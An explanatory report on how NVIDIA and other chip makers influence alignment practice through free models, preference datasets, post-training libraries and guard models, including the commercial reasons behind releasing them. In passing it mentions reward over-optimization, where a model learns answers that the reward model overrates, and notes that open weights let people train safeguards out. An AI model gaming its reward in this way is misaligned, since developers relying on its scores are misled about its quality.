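# How AI chip makers influence alignment practice through free software, models and datasets

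## What chip makers give away, and what alignment practice is

An accelerator is a chip designed to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The American company NVIDIA sells the best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU). AMD, Intel and Huawei sell rival accelerators, and Google and Amazon design their own for their cloud services. This report uses "chip maker" broadly to mean any company that designs accelerators, which includes all six.

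Depending on the company, these chip makers also give away finished models, training data, software for training models and tests for risky behaviour. Developers can often download them from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. Much of this material helps developers get a model to behave as intended, so that it answers the question, follows the rules of the business that runs it and refuses to help with crimes. Alignment practice is the set of training methods, data, filters and tests that developers actually use for this purpose. In AI safety research, alignment often also includes the more ambitious goal of keeping systems much more capable than people under human control. Everyday practice is narrower, but it is the part that a free library or dataset can change directly.

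### From a text predictor to an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. If someone types "I'm locked out of my flat. How can I open the door without a key?", a base model might continue with a second question, or with a signature and ads like those on a web forum.

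Post-training comes after this stage and shapes how the model answers and acts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as a long process with three main parts: imitating good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert has built open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

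Imitation is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. A person or another model writes a good reply to the locked-out tenant, advising them to ring the landlord, call a locksmith and have proof of address ready. The model then learns to reproduce that reply token by token. The arithmetic is the same as in the first stage, except that the developer usually counts only errors in predicting the reply, not the prompt, because the model doesn't need to predict users' questions.

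SFT shows the model one acceptable answer, but not which of two plausible answers is better. Preference data supplies that comparison. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door and the model produces two replies. Reply A explains how to find a locksmith and adds that a plastic card will sometimes slip a simple latch. Reply B refuses, because burglars ask the same question. A labeller who marks A as better creates one record of preference data, which consists of the prompt, the two answers and the verdict. A labeller working from stricter instructions might well have chosen B. Some datasets give each answer a score instead of picking a winner.

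A reward model turns many such verdicts into a general scoring rule. It is itself a language model, trained to output a number $r$ for any answer. The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, treats the gap between two scores as a statement about probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.3, the formula puts the chance that a labeller prefers A at about 77%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as likely as possible. The labellers' view of locked-out strangers then also affects the scores of answers to prompts that no labeller saw.

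Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work. The model answers the prompt many times, the reward model scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for a frozen copy from before this stage (the frozen policy), the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

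The second term measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen policy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty matters because a reward model only approximates what people want. A model optimized too strongly for the score learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, such as very long ones.

RLHF is expensive, since it needs a reward model and a steady supply of fresh answers. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which researchers introduced in May 2023, needs neither. It works on the stored pair directly and minimises

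$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi_0(A|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(B|x)}{\pi_0(B|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls as the model comes to favour reply A over reply B more strongly than the frozen policy did. DPO made little mark for some months. As Lambert recounts, the breakthrough models came only once developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, that is, smaller steps in training.

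Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a way of carrying out reinforcement learning, so a developer can use it inside RLHF. Older methods train an extra network, the value model, to estimate how well the model ought to do on a given prompt. GRPO takes the average of a group of answers as its yardstick instead:

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four replies to the tenant score 1.5, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.3. Subtracting the mean, 0.6, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.67, gives roughly 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training then pushes the model towards the first two replies and away from the others.

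The scores in GRPO need not come from a reward model. In mathematics or programming, a small program can check the answer, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No program can check whether the tenant got suitable advice, so scores for such prompts still depend on someone's preferences.

A guard model reads the prompt, and often the answer too, and labels them safe or unsafe so that an application can block unsafe material. It does not change the main model. The application may block the tenant's question if the guard model classifies it as planning a burglary rather than as a household problem. A recent example is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which sorts material into 23 safety categories in a dozen languages and lets companies add their own policies, according to Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*.

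Developers combine these methods differently, even within one company. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RLVR across many tasks at once, then a separate stage for software engineering, and then RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a long pipeline for the larger model, Super, that includes RLHF and a specialist "teacher" model for alignment, whose skills NVIDIA then transferred to the final model. The smaller model, Lightning, got only SFT and RLVR. A team that copies the Lightning recipe therefore has no separate RLHF stage, even if it never considered whether to include one.

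The amount of data has also grown. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, plus comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Ai2 published in 2024, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs. Few organisations can produce that much data from scratch, which is much of the reason ready-made data is appealing.

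### What each company publishes

NVIDIA's training software is called NeMo, and its language models are called Nemotron. The parts of NeMo that matter most for alignment are NeMo RL, a library for post-training; NeMo Gym, a collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning; NeMo Guardrails, which adds programmable limits to a chatbot; and NeMo Evaluator, for testing. NVIDIA publishes them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code. NVIDIA's *NeMo-RL* documentation lists support for SFT, DPO, reward models, GRPO and several newer methods, so a team can run every kind of training described above within the library.

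Catanzaro's *NVIDIA Launches Open Models and Data to Accelerate AI Innovation* counted more than 650 open models and 250 open datasets from NVIDIA on Hugging Face in October 2025, though that total includes robotics and biology. HelpSteer, a family of datasets with human ratings of answers, is the closest of these to preference training. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA also released the reward model it used for that model's RLHF, a component that developers often keep private.

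| Company | Training library | Models | Preference or safety data | Risk tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | NeMo RL, NeMo Gym | Nemotron 3 and 3.5; the reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra; Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (guard model) | HelpSteer, HelpSteer2; Nemotron-Posttraining-v3 (general post-training data) | Model Risk Bench (announced December 2026) |
| Google | | Gemma 4 | | |
| Amazon | | | | |
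| AMD | | | | |
| Intel | | | | |
| Huawei | | | | |

A blank cell means that no release had been confirmed as of late 2026, though the company may still have released something. The table is lopsided, so conclusions about NVIDIA do not necessarily apply to AMD or Huawei.

Some of the material in the NVIDIA row originated outside NVIDIA. The company used Google's Gemma 4 to translate English documents into twelve Indian languages and to grade the translations, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* acknowledges that a model may favour its own work when it acts as judge. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* explains that NVIDIA built a set of multiple-choice questions about moral situations from two academic collections, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry, and then had Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write out the reasoning. Anyone who trains a model on this NVIDIA dataset is therefore training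 it on moral reasoning worded by Alibaba's model.

### NVIDIA's releases, 2019 to 2026

The models that NVIDIA called "Nemotron-3" in 2023 and "Nemotron-4" in 2024 are unrelated to the current Nemotron 3 family and the coming Nemotron 4. The dates up to the end of 2025 come from *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an Interconnects interview that Lambert recorded in January 2026 with one of the NVIDIA vice presidents who lead the project.

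- 2019–2022: Megatron-LM, software for splitting one large model across many GPUs, followed by the NeMo Framework.
- November 2023: Nemotron-3 8B, with one chat version trained by SFT and another by RLHF.
- June 2024: Nemotron-4 340B, together with a reward model and an account of how NVIDIA generated synthetic training data.
- October 2024: Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which is NVIDIA's post-training of a model from Meta, with HelpSteer2 as the key dataset.
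- December 2025: Nemotron 3 Nano. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) presents NeMo RL and NeMo Gym as open source, so that outsiders can run reinforcement learning on a large scale.
- March 2026: a guide from NVIDIA for reproducing the full reinforcement learning of Nemotron 3 Super.
- 4 June 2026: Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The date is the one in NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 ultra 550b a55b* (2026), the model's download page.
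- 11 August 2026: Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model for specialised tasks, which Briski (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard Deliver Faster, Smarter, More Efficient*.
- October 2026: Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which also handles images and video. In the same week Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, presented a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on the risks of models that anyone can download.
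- 1 December 2026: the announcement of Nemotron 4. NVIDIA expects to release the first model, Nemotron 4 Super, in early 2027, and IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026) reports that Ultra and Lightning versions will follow. On the same day NVIDIA introduced Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for companies that deploy models.

The early entries are mostly tools for making training faster. Preference data and reward models appear from 2024. Risk tests appear only in the last few months, so there has been little time for any effect on the industry to show.

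### Who might use them

Outsiders know least about frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have the staff and money to write their own training software, and the most advanced developers no longer publish full details of how they train. Even NVIDIA has only partial information. In the Interconnects interview, Catanzaro says that large customers can tell the company only some of what they know about training, because that knowledge was expensive to gain and they guard it closely. Google is both a frontier lab and a chip maker, so it doesn't fit neatly into this grouping.

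Smaller model developers also train their own models, but they have fewer people and a stronger reason to borrow. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model from outside NVIDIA, cites NeMo RL, NeMo Gym and the Nemotron post-training data. These citations show that the developers knew the material, but not that it changed their choices. Catanzaro describes a family of models from ServiceNow, a business software company, that were post-trained on data from both ServiceNow and NVIDIA. Some developers also help NVIDIA. IT之家 names the French developer Mistral among the partners working with NVIDIA on Nemotron 4.

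Many more companies adapt an open model to their own documents, tools and rules instead of training one from scratch. NVIDIA (2026) names Scale AI, Ramp and AI21 as organisations that have post-trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and cites gains such as a 40-fold cut in running costs and 40% higher accuracy. As the vendor, NVIDIA chose which successes to report, and none of the figures measures whether the adapted models behave better. Klagges and Endres (2026), working on behalf of the consultancy TNG, likewise set out to add a skill in *Extending Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B VL with Agentic Web Development Capabilities*.

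Some adapters do work on the model's behaviour. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes extra safety training in four of the risk areas that NVIDIA and Microsoft had defined in their October paper. Its opening example is a defence analyst who asks a model to summarise public reports of an accident at a chemical plant, and then asks how to cause one. As with the locked-out tenant, the model has to tell a legitimate request from a dangerous one on a similar subject, but here far more is at stake. Scale AI had a reason to revisit that boundary, but a firm that adapts the same model to process invoices probably does not, and largely keeps the one NVIDIA's training set.

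The fourth group is academic and non-profit researchers, for whom the testimony is clearest. Lambert told Catanzaro that when his team at Ai2 reworks its post-training recipe, NVIDIA is "one of the only people we look at" for high-quality, openly licensed data. Cost is a large part of the reason. In his textbook, Lambert puts RLHF data budgets at around $100,000 to $1 million, more than open groups could afford, and notes that the reinforcement learning for one Ai2 model, Olmo 3.1 Think, took four weeks on 200 GPUs. Lambert is only one witness, though, and he is hardly tied to chip makers' tools, since he has helped build TRL and Open Instruct, free training software from Hugging Face and Ai2.

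Download counts would be a poor measure of whose practice the free tools shape, because these groups differ so much. A dataset might reach hundreds of laboratories and small firms but have no effect on the most widely used assistants. Or it might affect those assistants indirectly, through papers, new employees, or a method that everyone now considers normal.

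## The chip makers' case: free tools enlarge the market and help everyone

NVIDIA's executives have been fairly open that the company gives so much away for commercial reasons. In the Interconnects interview, Lambert asked Catanzaro why NVIDIA releases the Nemotron models. Catanzaro answered that NVIDIA's market grows whenever AI grows, and that many developers and researchers need open models to push AI forward. He said it would feel good to put the releases down to charity, but "this is actually a business decision".

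Catanzaro says Nemotron helps NVIDIA learn what chips to build and also supports developers outside the company. NVIDIA could do the first without publishing the model.

### Learning what to build

An accelerator is fast because its designers chose which calculations to speed up and left the rest to other machines. Catanzaro says, for example, that designers have to decide how precisely the chip should store numbers. They also have to know whether developers will use "mixture of experts" models, in which only some parts of the model work on each token, because such models need a different network between chips. And they have to judge whether developers will exploit sparsity by skipping calculations that contribute nothing. NVIDIA's GPUs have supported sparsity for several generations, but Catanzaro thinks developers still underuse it.

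Customers guard what they know about such questions, so NVIDIA runs the experiments itself. Catanzaro describes this as Nemotron's main role, and says its purpose is "to make it possible for NVIDIA to continue to exist as a company".

Kari Briski, the NVIDIA vice president in charge of generative AI software for businesses, had given much the same account a few months earlier. She told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Why Nvidia Is Building Its Own LLMs*, that training and running large models lets her team advise the designers of NVIDIA's GPUs, storage and networking. "We are not going for AGI," she said, meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, and she added that enough other companies were already trying to build it.

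Briski gave a more specific example in a podcast interview, Stack Overflow's *Even the chip makers are making LLMs* (2026). She described NVFP4, a compact number format that NVIDIA introduced with its Blackwell chips. Developers usually train a model with more precise numbers and compress it afterwards, which by her estimate reduces accuracy by one or two per cent. Training in the compact format from the start avoids that loss. She also said that the engineers who train Nemotron talk daily with those who plan the next chips, so recurring training problems can still influence the hardware's design.

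More recent news suggests that learning is no longer NVIDIA's only purpose. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reports that people working on Nemotron 4 told The Information the goal was to challenge the top open models worldwide. This doesn't strictly contradict Briski, who was talking about the large laboratories that sell closed models. But NVIDIA could learn what future chips need from a model that ranked tenth. It needs a model near the top only if it also wants to support outside developers by giving them one to build on.

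### What free models do for chip sales

Economists call two products complements when each makes the other more valuable, like printers and ink. If the price of one falls, people buy more of the other. Models, training data and training software are complements of accelerators, so a company that makes its money selling accelerators can gain by making the other three cheap.

Suppose a hospital is considering an assistant that drafts discharge letters. The project makes sense only if the letters are worth more than the combined cost of computing, a capable model, training examples and engineers. If a chip maker supplies the model and the examples for free, some hospitals that would have dropped the idea go ahead, and each of them has to buy or rent computing. Kantrowitz says NVIDIA benefits in the same way, because a company that gets an open model working to its liking may run bigger workloads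 with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Oracle, which then needs more NVIDIA hardware.

A rough calculation shows how little extra business this would have to bring in. It is an illustration, because NVIDIA doesn't publish what Nemotron costs. Catanzaro estimated in January 2026 that about 500 people worked on it more or less full time. Assume that each costs $1 million a year, including the computing they use, so that the total cost $C$ is $500 million. The gross margin $m$ is the share of each dollar of sales left after the cost of making the product. NVIDIA reported a margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In millions of dollars, the extra sales $S$ that would cover the cost are

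$$S = \frac{C}{m} = \frac{500}{0.748} \approx 668$$

For comparison, NVIDIA's results for the quarter to January 2026 show data-centre revenue of $62.3 billion. That rose to $75.2 billion in the April quarter, $89.0 billion in the July quarter and $107.6 billion in the October quarter, for a twelve-month total of $334.1 billion. The $668 million is 0.2% of that.

The assumed $1 million per person may well be too low, since training a model with 550 billion parameters takes a lot of computing. But if the true cost were four times that, NVIDIA would still need only about $2.7 billion of extra sales, or 0.8% of its data-centre revenue. It is harder to tell whether the sales really are extra, because NVIDIA's accounts don't separate the sales that Nemotron caused from those that would have happened anyway. A bank that tunes Nemotron on NVIDIA chips might otherwise have tuned another open model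 on the same chips, in which case Nemotron earned NVIDIA nothing from that bank.

In another respect, the calculation overstates how much NVIDIA must gain from giving Nemotron away. If NVIDIA has to build Nemotron anyway to design chips, releasing it adds only the cost of documentation and support, plus some legal risk. Lambert mentions the legal risk in the interview. Publishing the text a model was trained on can expose a company to claims over that text. Catanzaro admits that NVIDIA used to be "a little gun-shy" about such releases, and says its view of the benefits changed during 2025.

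The same reasoning suggests why NVIDIA publishes more than its rivals seem to. A free model that runs on anyone's chips enlarges the whole market, but the company that paid for it collects only its own share. If that share is $s$, the market has to grow by

$$\Delta M = \frac{C}{m\,s}$$

before the gift pays for itself. With the same cost and margin, a company with an invented share of 80% needs the market to grow by about $840 million. A company with 5% needs about $13.4 billion. The smaller company would do better to spend its money on software that makes popular models run well on its own chips. Google is in a different position again, because it sells access to its Gemini models as well as computing. Publishing Gemini's training data would help competitors imitate something that Google sells, whereas NVIDIA has much less to lose by publishing Nemotron's.

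Lambert put this point more sharply to Catanzaro, saying that only a company like NVIDIA has an obvious business model for open models, because it benefits when research happens on CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, and not on a rival's chips. Catanzaro replied that NVIDIA welcomes competition and isn't trying to prevent it, but is "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community". Both accounts can be true, since a company can welcome rivals in principle and still profit when new methods appear first on its own hardware.

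NVIDIA has since committed much more money to the same idea. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026), NVIDIA's founder and its chief executive at the time, announced on 3 September 2026 an agreement to buy the site for $12.93 billion. He argued that open models let businesses, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training every model from scratch. He promised that Hugging Face would go on supporting other companies' models and chips, and that NVIDIA computing "will not be required". At its current margin, NVIDIA would need about $17.3 billion of extra sales, roughly 5% of a year's data-centre revenue, to recover the price, although it would also own a business that it could run for profit or sell.

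A neutral Hugging Face would suit a company that sells most of the chips, so the promise of neutrality is believable as long as NVIDIA's market share stays high. The promise also depends on NVIDIA's management. Huang has since stepped down, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, is interim chief executive, as Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports. Hugging Face also maintains TRL, one of the main free alternatives to NVIDIA's own post-training library, so the purchase would give NVIDIA control of both.

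### Why this might be good for safety

The best safety argument for the chip makers is that their business doesn't depend on selling models. A company that sells access to a model has good reason to hide its training data and methods, because a competitor could use them to build a substitute. Catanzaro says NVIDIA's business runs on systems, so "we can afford to be more open with some of these things". Briski told Stack Overflow that even developers who release very good open models often withhold the data and the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, which they may regard as their "secret sauce". If she is right, a company that doesn't need to sell models is more likely to release material that could improve alignment across the industry.

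HelpSteer3, the 2025 successor to the HelpSteer2 dataset, contains 40,476 comparisons between two answers, according to NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* page. Up to three people judged each comparison, and each gave a sentence or two of reasoning. A second part contains 40,821 pairs of answers with up to three written critiques of every answer, which could mean as many as 245,000 critiques. Scale AI and the translation company Translated supplied the annotators. A university group studying how people criticise a chatbot's answers can download all of this for free and use it commercially.

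Publication also lets outsiders check the work. In one HelpSteer3 example, a user asks for a small program that scrambles a sentence of up to twenty words. Three annotators commented on the same answer. One complained that the program didn't enforce the twenty-word limit, while another praised it for doing so. The published code does enforce the limit, so the complaint is wrong. The annotators also disagreed about whether the scrambling was correct, partly because the user's instructions were ambiguous. In a private dataset, mistakes like this would still influence the trained model, but no outsider could trace them.

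Businesses have a practical interest in this kind of checking. Briski says that some customers couldn't trust models because they didn't know what had gone into them, and that NVIDIA got far more engagement once people could "interrogate the data". Chris Alexiuk, an NVIDIA engineer, similarly argues in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA engineer makes case for open AI models and wider access* (2026) that wide access to AI has to include the training data and methods as well as the weights (a model's parameters). Weights are enough to run a model and test its behaviour, but they don't show whether a particular refusal came from, say, an instruction to annotators that someone could correct. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* adds that a hospital or law firm can test an open model against its own criteria without sending confidential records to another company.

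How much this openness improves safety depends on whether outsiders examine the models. Briski speaks of a worldwide "red team", meaning outsiders who probe a model for failures and report them so that NVIDIA can correct them in the next release. That would be an advantage over a model that only its maker can examine closely. Counts of the safety flaws that outsiders had found and that NVIDIA had fixed would make the advantage easier to judge. As of March 2026, outsiders could not propose changes to the model itself as programmers do with open-source code, so NVIDIA decided which criticisms to act on. Briski said outsiders would be able to propose such changes in the future.

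Openness about Nemotron also doesn't reveal how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its assistants, and access to the weights helps anyone who wants to train the safeguards out of a model. Companies can also change their minds about openness. Lambert recalls that Meta's Llama models depended on Mark Zuckerberg's argument for open AI, which Lambert admired, until Zuckerberg moved away from it. NVIDIA's commitment looks sturdier because openness helps it sell chips, but it should last only as long as that remains true. Even if NVIDIA stopped, the data and code it has already released under open licences would remain in use.

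### Do chip makers gain from heavier methods?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that a chip seller has a stake in how people align models. Suppose two methods produce equally well-behaved models, and one needs ten times as much computing. The developer should prefer the cheaper method, but the company that sells the computing earns more from the other. In February 2026 Huang told investors that "compute is revenues" (Fortune, 2026). He meant that NVIDIA's customers need computing to generate the tokens they earn money from. The statement applies even more directly to NVIDIA, which sells the computing.

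Several alignment techniques use a lot of computing. A system can generate many answers to each prompt and keep the best one. It can also pass every request and answer through a guard model. Both add computing each time someone uses the system, so their cost grows with the number of users, while extra training is a one-time cost.

HelpSteer3 fits the sceptic's account well because NVIDIA used it for inference-time scaling, which means using more computing power when answering a request. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a process modelled on how people revise their work. A language model writes several drafts. A second model, trained on the annotators' critiques, comments on the drafts, and a third, trained on human edits, rewrites them using those comments. A fourth model selects the final answer. The last three models have 70 billion parameters each.

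The process raised scores on Arena Hard, a benchmark that is good at predicting how models will rank in votes by users of a public comparison site. NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 88.3% alone and 93.4% with the three helpers, the top score on 18 March 2025. First place meant little even then, because OpenAI's o1-mini scored 92.0% and the margins of error overlapped. Newer models have long since overtaken both. The improvement over the same model working alone was clearer, and an older 70-billion-parameter Nemotron gained even more, going from 84.9% to 92.7%.

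The amount of extra computing depends on the number of drafts. Suppose the 49-billion-parameter model writes ten drafts, each draft gets one critique and one edit, and the selector runs once. That takes 31 model calls instead of one. If every call handles about the same amount of text, and computing rises in proportion to a model's size, the full process needs about 40 times as much computing as a single answer. That might be worth the money for a medical question, but probably not for a request to shorten an email.

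None of this shows that NVIDIA chose the method to sell chips. The paper gives a technical reason. Inference-time scaling had already helped OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, but many of the training techniques behind it need verifiable answers. HelpSteer3 was an attempt to get similar gains on open-ended questions. OpenAI and DeepSeek have no chips to sell and pay for their computing, which gives them a financial reason to use less of it. They most likely adopted the same general approach because it works.

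NVIDIA also puts considerable effort into methods that use less computing. Its post-training library supports DPO, and its researchers developed SteerLM as another simpler alternative to RLHF. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a model that makes quick choices on behalf of AI agents, and advertised it as "lowering compute consumption". NVIDIA's free datasets also save computing. Briski called them a gift to other model builders because generating synthetic data takes a lot of computing. Every team that downloads the data can skip that step, and NVIDIA loses whatever it would have earned if the team had generated the data itself.

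Efficiency is weaker evidence than it first appears, however, because cheaper answers can raise total spending on computing. If the cost of an answer falls by half and people ask for three times as many, spending rises by 50%. Some of the savings that NVIDIA advertises may come from model sellers' profits rather than from computing. *Nemotron Labs* reports that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, tuned Nemotron 3 Ultra to match leading closed models on complex legal work at a tenth of the cost per run or less. If the comparison uses the prices that customers pay for closed models, those prices include the seller's profit, so Harvey's saving could come partly out of the seller's earnings and leave more of the budget for chips. Other savings, such as those from NVFP4 on Blackwell chips, depend on NVIDIA's own hardware, so the company has good reason to offer them.

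The most informative cases are therefore methods that save computing on any chip and don't obviously lead people to use more of it. DPO comes close, since a company usually aligns a given model only a few times, however little the training costs. NVIDIA's support for it suggests that the company isn't simply promoting whatever uses the most computing. The earlier arithmetic also supports this. If 0.2% of data-centre revenue is enough to pay for Nemotron, ordinary growth in the number of AI projects can justify the programme without NVIDIA steering anyone towards wasteful methods. On present evidence, growth is the better explanation of why the tools are free. The tools may still favour methods that use more computing, because engineers who have plenty of GPUs may get used to such methods and pass the habit on in their examples, without anyone having planned it.

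Comparing methods at equal cost would help to tell these possibilities apart. A researcher could set a total budget for training a model and using it to answer a year's worth of questions, then test whether the methods NVIDIA recommends still perform best. If NVIDIA kept recommending a method that uses more computing power after a cheaper one had matched it, the sceptic would have a much stronger case.

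Default settings offer another test. Libraries for reinforcement learning come with example configurations that fix settings such as how many answers the model writes for each prompt. Researchers could compare NVIDIA's examples with those in Open Instruct, from Ai2, which has to pay for its computing. If NVIDIA's numbers were consistently higher but the resulting models were no better, that would suggest a bias, though it would not show the cause. If the Hugging Face purchase goes through, researchers could also compare TRL's defaults before and after NVIDIA had any say in them, because the library's code history is public.

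## Two rival readings: chip makers steer the field, or they follow it

A bias in NVIDIA's default settings would matter only if other developers copied them, and how much they do is debatable. On one reading, free tools steer alignment practice because developers tend to use whatever is available and runs well. On the other, chip makers follow the field by packaging methods that researchers elsewhere have already invented and shown to work.

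Neither reading has an organised group of supporters. The people who argue that tools steer research are mostly concerned with chips or market power, not alignment. Nobody seems to have published the opposite view, that chip makers follow the field, as a thesis about alignment, so this section bases it on the history of the techniques.

### The hardware lottery

The theory behind the steering reading comes from *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google. She used the term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

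Her argument starts from the fact that a new idea can succeed only if it is sound, a machine can run it, and that machine is convenient to program. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but couldn't get parts made precisely enough to build it. Others had to rediscover several of his ideas a century later.

Researchers usually take their machines as given, so they can easily dismiss a good idea because it runs poorly on the hardware they have. Hooker's main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. Most of the parts needed for deep networks existed by 1989, but by her count the field took about three more decades to accept them. Ordinary processors pass data to and from memory through a single channel, which makes them slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. GPUs, designed for graphics and games, do many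 simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another paper reported doing the same with two cores and four GPUs.

Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, two programming languages that were well suited to logical rules but awkward for writing neural networks. Hooker thinks this partly explains why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

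The last step is specialisation. When Hooker wrote, a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so designers built for calculations that customers already needed. The resulting chips make established methods faster and leave unusual ones further behind. She cites capsule networks, an unconventional design for recognising images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI and calls the effect double-edged, because concentrating on what already runs well also speeds up progress.

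Hooker admits that the theory is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. The theory also covers tools in general, whether or not they are free. Catanzaro's recollections in the Interconnects interview connect it to free tools. In 2006 NVIDIA's chief scientist visited Berkeley, where Catanzaro was a graduate student, and encouraged people to try CUDA. Catanzaro had been speeding up a machine-learning method called the support vector machine on a different kind of chip. He rewrote one piece in CUDA in about fifteen minutes, found that it ran about 200 times faster than his code for an ordinary processor, and switched.

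The tool changed which chip he used, but he was still training support vector machines. In his other example, Catanzaro credits NVIDIA's outreach with helping to make possible AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that convinced much of the field to take up deep learning. In that case, easy access to GPUs helped one method beat others. Whether free tools steer alignment depends on which of these examples is more typical.

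Some simple arithmetic suggests how hardware might favour particular alignment methods. The older form of RLHF keeps four networks in memory: the model in training, the frozen policy, the reward model and the value model. As a rule of thumb, a network in training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and one that only runs needs 2. If every network has 70 billion parameters, the total in gigabytes is

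$$M = 70 \times (16\,n_{\text{training}} + 2\,n_{\text{running}})$$

The older method trains two networks and runs two others, which takes 2,520 gigabytes of memory. GRPO drops the value model and needs 1,400. DPO also drops the reward model and needs 1,260. The three methods therefore need at least 32, 18 and 16 80-gigabyte GPUs respectively, not counting memory for the text itself.

A laboratory short of GPUs therefore had a good reason to prefer GRPO or DPO, no matter who wrote its software. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that introduced GRPO, presented the memory saving as one of its advantages. If GPUs had come with five times as much memory, the value model might have remained common for longer. This is a mild hardware lottery, but NVIDIA would not have sought this outcome, since the methods that gained from it need fewer of its chips.

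Software could also put some safety methods at a disadvantage. Some researchers want to make models safer by reading or adjusting their internal calculations while they generate text. Software built for fast generation often doesn't expose those calculations, so such a method may look slow and impractical regardless of how well it works.

### What competition authorities have said

Competition authorities have also looked at dependence on NVIDIA's software, but to find out whether customers could realistically buy another company's chips.

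Official language about CUDA has grown firmer. *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024), from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, reported others' concerns about the sector's dependence on CUDA but did not present them as its own finding. In November 2025, in a note for the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), France itself wrote that the wide use of CUDA creates "a fundamental dependence" between hardware and software. A background paper by OECD staff for the same discussion concluded that CUDA "has in essence become the industry standard", while mentioning several attempts to build open alternatives.

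Authorities in Asia have reached similar views. The Japan Fair Trade Commission's *生成AIに関する実態調査報告書ver.1.0（概要）* (2025), a survey of the generative AI market, puts NVIDIA's share of the world GPU market at about 80% and attributes it to both the chips' performance and development tools such as CUDA. Japan's note to the OECD adds that the leading manufacturer's development environment generally supports only its own GPUs. South Korea's regulator addressed free distribution most directly. According to the summary in *'생성형 AI와 경쟁' 보고서*, it found that NVIDIA benefits from "preemption effects" because it distributes CUDA free of charge, meaning that the tool reached developers first and made it harder for later rivals to win them over.

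Two investigations could test these views. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (The Next Web) describes reliance on CUDA as one of the two main issues in the French case, which began with a raid on NVIDIA's offices in September 2023. The regulator has not confirmed that it will bring charges, and NVIDIA says it complies with competition rules. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that US officials are asking whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether NVIDIA could use the site to hurt rivals. NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

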